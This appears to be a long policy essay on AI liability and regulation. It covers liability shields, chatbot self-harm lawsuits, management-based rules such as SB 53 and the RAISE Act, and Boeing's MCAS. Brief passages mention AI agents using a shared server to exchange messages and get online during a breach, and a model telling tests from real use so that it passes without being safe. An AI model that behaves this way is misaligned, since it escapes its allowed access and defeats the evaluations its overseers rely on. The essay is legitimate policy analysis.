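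A shielded firm may stop looking for better safety measures. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional shields could "ossify" safety practices. In the phishing example, a complete shield for any developer that installs the filter would remove the developer's reason to do the research, even under strict liability. A partial shield can have the same effect. The research costs $3 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it's worthwhile for the developer only if it would otherwise pay for at least three-quarters of that harm. A shield that cut its damages by 30% would put it below that threshold and end the project.

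A voluntary shield also attracts firms that already have good reason to be careful, rather than those that most need an incentive. A firm rich enough to pay the whole $200 billion would gladly spend an extra $190 million on the comprehensive programme to get complete protection. The developer with $5 billion in assets wouldn't, because it expects to pay only $50 million in damages if it uses the basic programme. For the pathogen chatbot, Ball's shield would remove the liability that matters most, since the harm would come from a customer's misuse.

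A defence can easily go too far, as it does in Rhode Island's 2026 bill. *H 5224*, a 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly, offered the human-standard defence only against strict liability. The 2026 bill makes the defence absolute and extends it to claims under existing law. Suppose a cheap change would make a medical model ten times as reliable as a careful doctor, but the developer doesn't make it. Today, a patient harmed by the model can at least try to sue for negligence. Under the 2026 bill, the developer would win by showing that its model had done as well as a careful doctor, so a bill meant to help victims would leave some of them worse off.

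Ramakrishnan proposes an alternative that might spread good measures without stopping the search for better ones. A developer that caused a catastrophe would owe extra damages or penalties if it had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Its directors could also be personally liable. Firms would have a strong reason to copy their most careful competitor, and ordinary damages would still give that competitor a reason to improve.

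If a legislature wants a shield anyway, the shield should cover only the harms that the standard was written to prevent, and it should expire unless someone reviews the standard. A developer that installed the email filter might then be protected from claims over phishing for two years, but not from claims over anything else the agent did.

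## Check whether liability makes firms find new safeguards

If Weil is right, a firm that expects to pay for harm will look for safety measures that nobody has thought of yet. Economists have tested similar claims on manufacturers and medical device companies. Their evidence suggests that liability often encourages safety research, unless the firm that has to pay finds it easier to leave the market. Chatbot makers have been another test case since 2024, and so far they have mostly responded to liability with safeguards that other companies were already using.

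### Research spending by manufacturers

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Among firms with low to moderate liability costs, those with higher costs did more research. They estimate that average liability costs raised a firm's research spending, relative to its size, by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on how to make them, which fits courts' growing willingness at the time to find product designs defective.

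This is weaker evidence for Weil than the 15% figure might make it seem. Firms with novel or dangerous products may both pay more for liability insurance and do more research, without one causing the other. Research spending also covers new features unrelated to safety.

At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative. Private aircraft seem to have reached that point. According to Viscusi, liability insurance came to cost an average of $100,000 per plane, and Cessna stopped producing private aircraft. Victims or their survivors sued the manufacturer after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. Safer designs could do little to reduce that cost, so Cessna had more to gain by leaving the market. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that liability burdens new products with uncertain risks the most, and so often blocks inventions that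 would reduce accidents.

### The suppliers who left

The best evidence of this kind of damage comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with the implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits after a maker of breast implants failed. Implants brought these suppliers little revenue and a lot of legal risk, so many stopped selling to implant makers.

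*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants because they had separate problems that would have distorted the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients lost interest in implants. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, before counting any benefit from fewer failures.

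In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect.

They expect the same problem wherever harms are hard to predict and many of a supplier's customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and they mention AI as an example. A developer that rents its model to thousands of start-ups is in a similar position to DuPont. It can refuse to serve an app that brings in 0.1% of its revenue but might cost it a billion dollars in court. But DuPont had little control over how a jaw joint performed, whereas a developer can often make every app safer by retraining one model. Liability might therefore lead a developer to work on safety, even though it only drove DuPont away.

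### Suits against the manufacturer

The results are more encouraging when patients sue the company that made the device. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued firm was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Its rivals' applications in that category also fell, by about half as much. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and they didn't fall in other categories.

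The firms kept doing research in the meantime. A larger share of their patents in the affected field mentioned safety or used words such as "error" and "failure", although the share went back to normal afterwards. Devices they introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of death and injury, and those reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors using the new devices less.

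So a lawsuit seems to speed up the search for safer designs but delay their release. One likely reason for the delay is that in some American states a victim's lawyer can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer could hold back a better safeguard during a suit for the same reason. A legislature could reduce the delay by barring courts from treating a later improvement as proof of an earlier fault.

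The effect also depends on what the public can see. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report problems in unpublished summaries, which covered 5.8 million reports. Only the published reports made lawsuits more likely. Liability gives a firm little reason to prevent harms that only it knows about, which is a good argument for making AI developers report incidents.

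In 2008, a Supreme Court ruling protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state lawsuits. Suits over those devices then fell relative to suits over other high-risk devices, and those that remained were no longer associated with a drop in new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits were less often about design, which would explain why they had less effect on what firms developed.

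Users' liability can matter too. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors who were less exposed to lawsuits presumably had less reason to pay for safer equipment. Similarly, a hospital that might be liable for an AI system's bad advice could push the developer to improve the system.

### A scare that changed no liability rule

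Firms sometimes respond in the same way when the law hasn't changed. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Over the next two years, *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patents for controlling or reducing radiation then rose by about 110% relative to patents for other features of the same kinds of machine. The base was small, so this was roughly 14 extra patents a year. With other comparison groups, the rise was between 36% and 87%. Applications to sell new radiation devices rose by about 30%, though that estimate is less certain.

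The FDA concluded that the scanner manufacturers had broken none of its rules, but their customers had become worried. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, and hospitals replaced their scanners sooner. Some of the new features were simple alerts, but manufacturers also returned to a long-abandoned way of building the image that was slower and less sharp but needed much less radiation.

Publicity alone can therefore produce new safety measures, at least when customers care about the people at risk. It would probably do less about the pathogen risk. The scanner case also shows that a safeguard that appears after a lawsuit may not have been caused by it, since bad publicity often comes at the same time.

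### Chatbots and self-harm

That problem is especially severe for chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, alleging that intimate conversations with its chatbots led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life. She also sued the company's founders and Google (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death (Ayanian, 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

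| Date | In court | Safeguards and government action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces a crisis pop-up, changes for under-18s and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets Garcia's case go ahead | |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
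| September 2025 | | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies; parents testify in the Senate; OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | | California enacts a law on companion chatbots; OpenAI reports on retraining ChatGPT for crises; Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | OpenAI begins a wider launch of age prediction |
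| February 2026 | A California court coordinates twelve cases against OpenAI | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy; eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The twelve coordinated cases include claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Most of the private suits seem to concern harm to users. An exception is a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

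### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, so the companies have a lot to gain by calling a chatbot a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway decided that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under that decision, the app would presumably count as a product in a complaint that it posed as a real person, but not in a complaint about a character's opinions.

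The judge also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, and she let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker. These rulings assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether a case can proceed. The case settled before a jury could examine those allegations.

Other courts don't have to agree with her. California's courts, for instance, have split over whether social media platforms are products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* discusses a case in which the court held that they were not, but the plaintiffs won on negligence anyway.

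Character.AI's bankruptcy could make the decision about Google more important, because a family that sued Character.AI now might collect very little. The company had more than $50 million in debt, and Disney's opening bid of $20 million would cover less than 40% of it, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in its court filing, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

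Such a family would have good reason to look for a richer defendant, as Vitek's patients did. If courts often let victims recover damages from the company behind the model, developers may stop supplying models to companion apps. That could be good if the apps are dangerous for teenagers and nobody knows how to fix them. It would be worse if developers also refused to supply a careful counselling service because it looked just as risky.

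### Where the safeguards came from

| Safeguard | Already known? | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Referring users to a crisis line | Yes. Google's search engine began showing a suicide hotline in 2010 | At Character.AI, it appeared at about the time of Garcia's suit. ChatGPT did this before Raine's parents sued |
| Parental controls | Yes. Game consoles and social networks had them | Garcia's suit, press coverage, then the suit against OpenAI |
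| Age prediction | Yes. Instagram and YouTube were already estimating users' ages | The Raine suit and the FTC's inquiry. OpenAI announced it on the day of the Senate hearing |
| Ending open-ended chat for under-18s | Yes. Age limits are much older than chatbots | Several suits, a ruling, press coverage, regulators' questions and California's law |
| Better answers in long or distressed conversations | Partly. The training methods were familiar, but making them work for this was research | Complaints about flattery, press coverage and OpenAI's own earlier work, then the Raine suit |

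The first four are mainly examples of deploying and spreading measures that outsiders had thought of years earlier and the AI companies adapted to a new product. The last is the closest to finding a new measure. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and it worked with more than 170 clinicians on better responses. Clinicians knew what a good answer would look like, but only OpenAI could retrain the model to give it.

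This doesn't refute Weil, because the suits rely on existing law, with its doubts about negligence and what counts as a product, and so don't test the strict rule he proposes. Firms may also have done research they haven't published. But conditions here are favourable for liability, since the victims are identifiable and there are written records of what the chatbot told them. If firms mainly copied old safeguards even here, we should be cautious about expecting liability to produce new ones for the pathogen risk.

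### Why the dates can't settle the cause

OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after Raine's parents sued it, but eleven months after Garcia sued Character.AI. OpenAI may have responded to its own lawsuit and ignored its competitor's, but the dates fit other explanations too.

The same deaths led to lawsuits, news stories, hearings and new laws, often within weeks of one another. When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for teenagers, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. California had just passed a law that would require operators of companion chatbots, from January 2026, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company that adopted such a procedure in late 2025 might have been responding to a lawsuit or preparing for the law.

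Some of the work also began before the suits. Three weeks before Raine's parents sued, OpenAI said it was working with doctors on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Character.AI announced its first package of safeguards within about a day of Garcia's suit. That is too soon for the company to have designed them in response, although it may have known that a suit or a damaging article was coming.

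Comparing these companies with one that nobody had sued would help, but it is hard to find one that wasn't under similar pressure. Two weeks after Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot guidelines in August 2025, the company restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. That suggests publicity can be enough, but Meta was already facing many lawsuits over social media and teenagers, and its lawyers could read about Garcia's case. If a lawsuit also leads companies that weren't sued to add safeguards, comparing them with the companies that were sued will make liability look less effective than it is.

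Galasso and Luo could compare dozens of firms and many types of device over 25 years, but the chatbot cases involve a handful of companies over two years. Internal documents that come out in court may therefore be more useful than statistics. If engineers had proposed parental controls in 2023 and managers had turned them down until the week of the lawsuit, that would be strong evidence that liability prompted the launch. If the company had planned the launch since the spring, the lawsuit would deserve much less credit.

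### Whether the safeguards work

Most of the public evidence measures what chatbots write, and very little measures what happens to their users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its retrained model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version, so failures fell by about three-fifths. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and used an automated grader, so an outside test would be more convincing.

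OpenAI argues in its defence that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If so, the referrals worked as designed and didn't save him. We can't tell from one death how often referrals help, because people who called the number and recovered don't appear in a lawsuit. But his death suggests that a chatbot that keeps talking after 100 referrals needs another safeguard, such as ending the conversation or alerting another person.

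Parental controls only help if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees to link the accounts. The families who do this may well be the ones who were already paying attention. Age prediction doesn't depend on parents, but it can mistake a teenager for an adult, or an adult for a teenager, because of how they write. Character.AI's restriction may protect teenagers on that service very well but send some of them to one with weaker safeguards.

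To find out whether any of this reduces self-harm, researchers would need to know how people use the chatbots and what happens to those people afterward. Galasso and Luo had reports of injuries but no record of how much doctors used each device. The chatbot companies have detailed records of use but rarely learn how a user is doing a month later. Linking those records to users' later outcomes would raise serious privacy problems, and a company facing dozens of lawsuits has little reason to volunteer for such a study.

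### What the states are suing over

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for some users' suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

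Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They use the same lawyers and their complaints share much of their text, but each state filed in its own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. As evidence of false reassurance, they cite OpenAI's age rating and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

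These claims give OpenAI a different incentive from a family's claim for damages. A firm accused of exaggerating its product's safety can make the product safer, or it can stop making the promise, which is much cheaper. A penalty for deception could even discourage a firm from publishing its plans for dealing with a risk, since deception is easier to prove when the firm has broken a pledge than when it never made one. A settlement that required particular safeguards, with outside checks, would avoid these problems, but the states would need to know which safeguards work.

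Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the states cite the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI paused some training and set new time limits for stopping its agents about two months before the states sued. The suits therefore did not prompt those measures, although fear of being sued may have played some part.

Courts can also order a firm to act before awarding damages. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended, about a week after his former girlfriend sued, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the order was to last until a hearing in May. A suit from November 2026 seeks no damages but asks for a far broader order, which would halt the development of frontier models.

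## Match the form of regulation to what the regulator can know

A judge can order a firm to suspend an account or halt a project, but only after somebody sues. A legislature that wants firms to act before anyone gets hurt can regulate them directly. The main forms of regulation differ in how much the regulator has to know.

### Five rules for one chatbot

Suppose a regulator wants to stop the pathogen chatbot from helping amateurs. It could issue any of these orders:

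| Form | The order | What the regulator must know | Who searches for the measure | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Remove the papers on this list from the training data | Which papers matter, and that removing them works | The regulator | Remove the papers but keep textbooks that explain them |
| Performance standard | Expert testers must get usable help in fewer than one attempt in 1,000 | How attackers behave, and what counts as usable help | The developer | Train the model to pass the test |
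| Management-based regulation | Study how the model could help someone grow a pathogen, write a plan to prevent it and follow the plan | What a good study and a good plan look like | The developer | Study only the problems that are cheap to fix |
| Disclosure | Publish the results of your pathogen tests | Which results are informative, and whether they are true | The developer, if anyone | Publish only the flattering tests |
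| Prior approval | Don't release the model until we agree that it is safe | Enough to judge the developer's evidence | The developer | Leave out bad results, or change the model after approval |

A prescriptive rule is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can search the training data for the listed papers. But if the regulator lists the wrong papers, every developer makes the same mistake. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) adds that naming a technology can remove a firm's reason to look for a cheaper one.

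A performance standard lets the developer choose its method, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, or checking who its users are. The regulator then has to measure the result, but it can't count the outbreaks the standard prevented. It needs a substitute, such as how often expert testers succeed in misusing the model. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, repeated for each new version. Even then, a model that can distinguish tests from real use might pass without being safe.

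Management-based regulation leaves the search for safety measures to the developer, which knows its own system best. The regulator doesn't need to know which papers matter, but it must be able to recognise a poor study. For example, a developer that wants to keep its model's medical knowledge can study ten minor weaknesses thoroughly and write only a paragraph about the one whose fix would remove that knowledge.

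Disclosure rules require the least knowledge from a regulator, but their record is mixed. Large American factories must publicly report their toxic releases, and reported releases fell by more than 45% in the programme's first two decades. However, Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* found no evidence that reporting led chlorine manufacturers to adopt cleaner technology. For the pathogen risk, an attacker could also use detailed published results to choose a chatbot.

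Under prior approval, the developer has to persuade the regulator before release, so a regulator that doesn't understand the model delays it instead of letting it through. Delay is an advantage when the risk is a catastrophe, but it harms patients if the model is safe and good at medicine.

### When to require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer choose among the first three forms based on how cheaply the government can measure results and how much firms differ. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can tell them which measures to adopt. If it can measure results cheaply, it can set a performance standard. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

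The main example is food safety. Laboratory results for contaminated meat may arrive after the meat has left the plant, and no two juice processors use the same ingredients, methods and building. Regulators therefore make each processor identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, and record whether it stays within them.

Frontier AI fits these criteria more because its models change over time than because its developers differ from one another. The American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, whereas there are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, and they build rather similar models. But Coglianese and Lazer also count changes over time as differences, and a filter that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's.

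There are so few AI developers that a regulator with a dozen safety plans to read could read them all before the developers relied on them. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the FDA in the United States checks them later, apparently because it has too few staff for the number of firms.

Besides reading the plans, a regulator needs to penalize developers enough that they don't gain by ignoring them. Suppose that studying the pathogen risk costs $1 million, and the study shows that removing the right papers would cost another $10 million in lost sales. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a developer that cares only about profit will study the risk and remove the papers only if its expected penalty is more than $10 million for ignoring its plan and more than $11 million for having no plan. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

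Punishing only the firms that ignore their plans can discourage firms from looking for problems. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save a firm $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to the firm. If the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the firm can expect to lose $100,000 and won't do the study. The regulator therefore has to require the study as well.

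They also concede that whatever makes other kinds of rule hard to write may make good management hard to define. For AI, this seems to be the approach's most serious weakness.

### Whether plans reduce harm

The United States introduced food-safety plans for meat and poultry in the late 1990s. The share of samples containing salmonella then fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Recorded illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons don't control for other causes. One such cause is likely the salmonella performance standards that the Department of Agriculture set under the same 1996 rules.

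Many of the plans were also poor. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44, and at 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but their traditional job was to look at carcasses and smell them. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, able to confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether they were the right tests.

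The best evidence comes from factories. During the 1990s, 14 American states required them to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those states with the rest. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by 30% more, according to Stavins and Miller, whose project included the study. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant.

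Some of the decline in reported pollution may not be real, because a plant only has to report a chemical if it uses more than a certain amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first and 500 pounds of the second, but its use of the second has dropped just below the threshold. Its reported releases fall by about half, although its real releases fall by only 0.5%. Stavins and Miller estimate that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Because plants in every state faced federal thresholds, Bennear's comparison should be less vulnerable to this problem, unless the planning rules gave plants an extra reason to get below them.

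The result may not carry over to AI. Massachusetts required plants to write plans but not to carry them out. About 80% of plants in one survey carried out at least some of their projects anyway, probably because wasting fewer chemicals saves money. The chatbot's developer wouldn't have that incentive, because removing biology papers from the training data saves no money.

When regulators know what to do, a conventional rule can achieve much more. Gray and Shadbegian studied a 1998 federal rule for pulp and paper mills, using data on about 150 mills. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the 99% the government had predicted, although some other pollutants fell by less than expected. The government knew that the chloroform came from bleaching pulp with chlorine, and the industry had other ways to bleach pulp.

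Regulators should probably require plans while nobody knows a measure that works, then replace part of those plans with a firmer rule once somebody finds one. If one developer shows that removing certain papers works without harming its model's medical answers, the regulator then has little reason to let other developers spend years studying the question.

### Three laws that rely on developers' plans

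The European Union, California and New York have chosen mainly management-based rules for frontier AI, with some disclosure. The EU's version is the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers may show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by signing the code or in some other way. Meta refused to sign, but its duties under the act still apply.

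| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the safety measures | The developer, following detailed steps | The developer | The developer |
| Main documents | A safety framework and a risk report on each model, both for the EU AI Office | A public safety framework and a public report on each model | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
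| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations on one account |
| Enforcement | The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

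The European code gives the regulator the most information. Developers that sign it must assess four named risks, including help with biological weapons, and set measurable thresholds for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the risk report by the time the model goes on sale, including any parts the developer withholds from the public, but it doesn't have to approve the report before the model can be sold. Developers have little evidence yet of how strictly the Commission will use its power to fine.

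In California, a developer with revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This should help with the quiet revisions that Zhu found. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

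But the law might not make the developer report that its chatbot had helped someone with a pathogen. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the developer must report the harm when such a risk materialises. If it discovers the conversations before anyone grows the pathogen, it may have nothing to report. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

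California's frontier AI law may not have required a report of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, one of the best-documented AI accidents of 2026. The breach is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so it would meet the law's definition only if the models had used deception against OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents used a shared server to exchange messages and get online, but lawyers could argue at length about whether that was deception.

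The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. The developer could argue that all of its chatbot's information came from published papers. A prosecutor would reply that patient, interactive tutoring is not substantially similar to those papers, and a court would have to decide.

A developer that can be punished for breaking its own plan has a reason to write a vague one. An early dispute under SB 53 was about how to read such a plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

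New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have set a kind of performance standard by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, largely follows California's law and drops the ban.

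New York kept some useful differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers at their expense and can add reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The power to add duties could matter more than the deadline, because the office could require reports of near misses without a new law.

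Accounts of New York's penalties conflict. BillTrack50 lists up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation. Either amount is tiny for a large developer. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it $600 million.

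The study and the missing papers would cost $11 million. The EU's maximum fine would be enough to motivate this developer if it saw a 2% chance of having to pay it. California's fines would be enough only if the state could prove at least a dozen separate violations and the developer was certain of getting caught. The actual pressure is somewhat greater, because a developer that breaks a published promise may also lose customers or lawsuits.

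Both state laws cover only developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. As with the toxic chemicals, a developer can get below the threshold without making anything safer, here by training more efficiently. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

Federal law could also override both states' laws. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states just over a week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The administration also wants Congress to replace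 state laws with a federal one, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Developers have to obey the state laws unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them.

### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

Prior approval can depend on the firm's knowledge just as heavily as letting firms write their own plans. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, must certify every new type of airliner, but it has long delegated much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, who check designs on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX.

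The MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't update the safety assessment it had given the FAA, and some of the FAA staff responsible for the plane didn't know about the change.

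The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was also unaware, and it agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Boeing had a strong motive to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

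Congressional investigators also found that some of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about a 2012 simulator test but didn't tell the FAA about it. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS in both fatal crashes, which killed 346 people in total. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Better disclosure by Boeing might have prevented the first crash, but after that crash the FAA knew enough to act more firmly than it did.

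In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the pilots, and about changes to it. The FAA must review new and unusual safety-critical features itself before it delegates work on them, and it approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks.

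AI developers also change their products after assessing them. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. Suppose the developer of the pathogen chatbot tests it, then connects it to a search engine that can find the papers the developer removed. Its managers may consider this a routine update, much as Boeing seems to have treated the change to MCAS. A regulator could avoid the problem by listing changes that always require a new assessment, such as new tools, weaker safeguards or permission to work unsupervised for longer.

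### Warning signs

If a plan never changes in an industry that releases several models a year, the engineers probably aren't using it. But frequent changes may weaken the plan, as many of those in Zhu's study did. The most reassuring changes follow from a test or an accident and require the developer to give something up.

An absence of incident reports is harder to interpret. Suppose each developer averages one reportable incident a year, and incidents are independent. The chance that a given developer has none in a given year is 37%, so a lack of reports from one developer is little cause for concern. The chance that eight developers all have none is about 1 in 3,000. If a regulator receives no reports from any of them, it should suspect that developers are missing or withholding incidents, or that its own definition of an incident is too narrow. It can test the definition by checking whether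 it covers accidents reported in the news.

A rise in reports may be good news. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* similarly argues that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower the releases that factories report, depending on whether the regulators can verify the figures. A regulator that treats every increase in reports as a failure will teach developers to report less.

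The regulator should also be suspicious of a plan that contains only measures the developer would have taken anyway. The developer of the pathogen chatbot might promise to ban users who ask openly about weapons, which costs it almost nothing, and never mention the training data. The regulator can ask which measures the developer considered and rejected, and what each would have cost.

Finally, a regulator that has never sent back a plan should check its own work. The meat inspectors visited plants every day, but specialists found most of the bad plans only by reviewing a small sample in depth. An AI regulator could ask a public testing institute to review two or three developers' plans in depth each year and test their models.

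## Decide what to give to auditors and insurers

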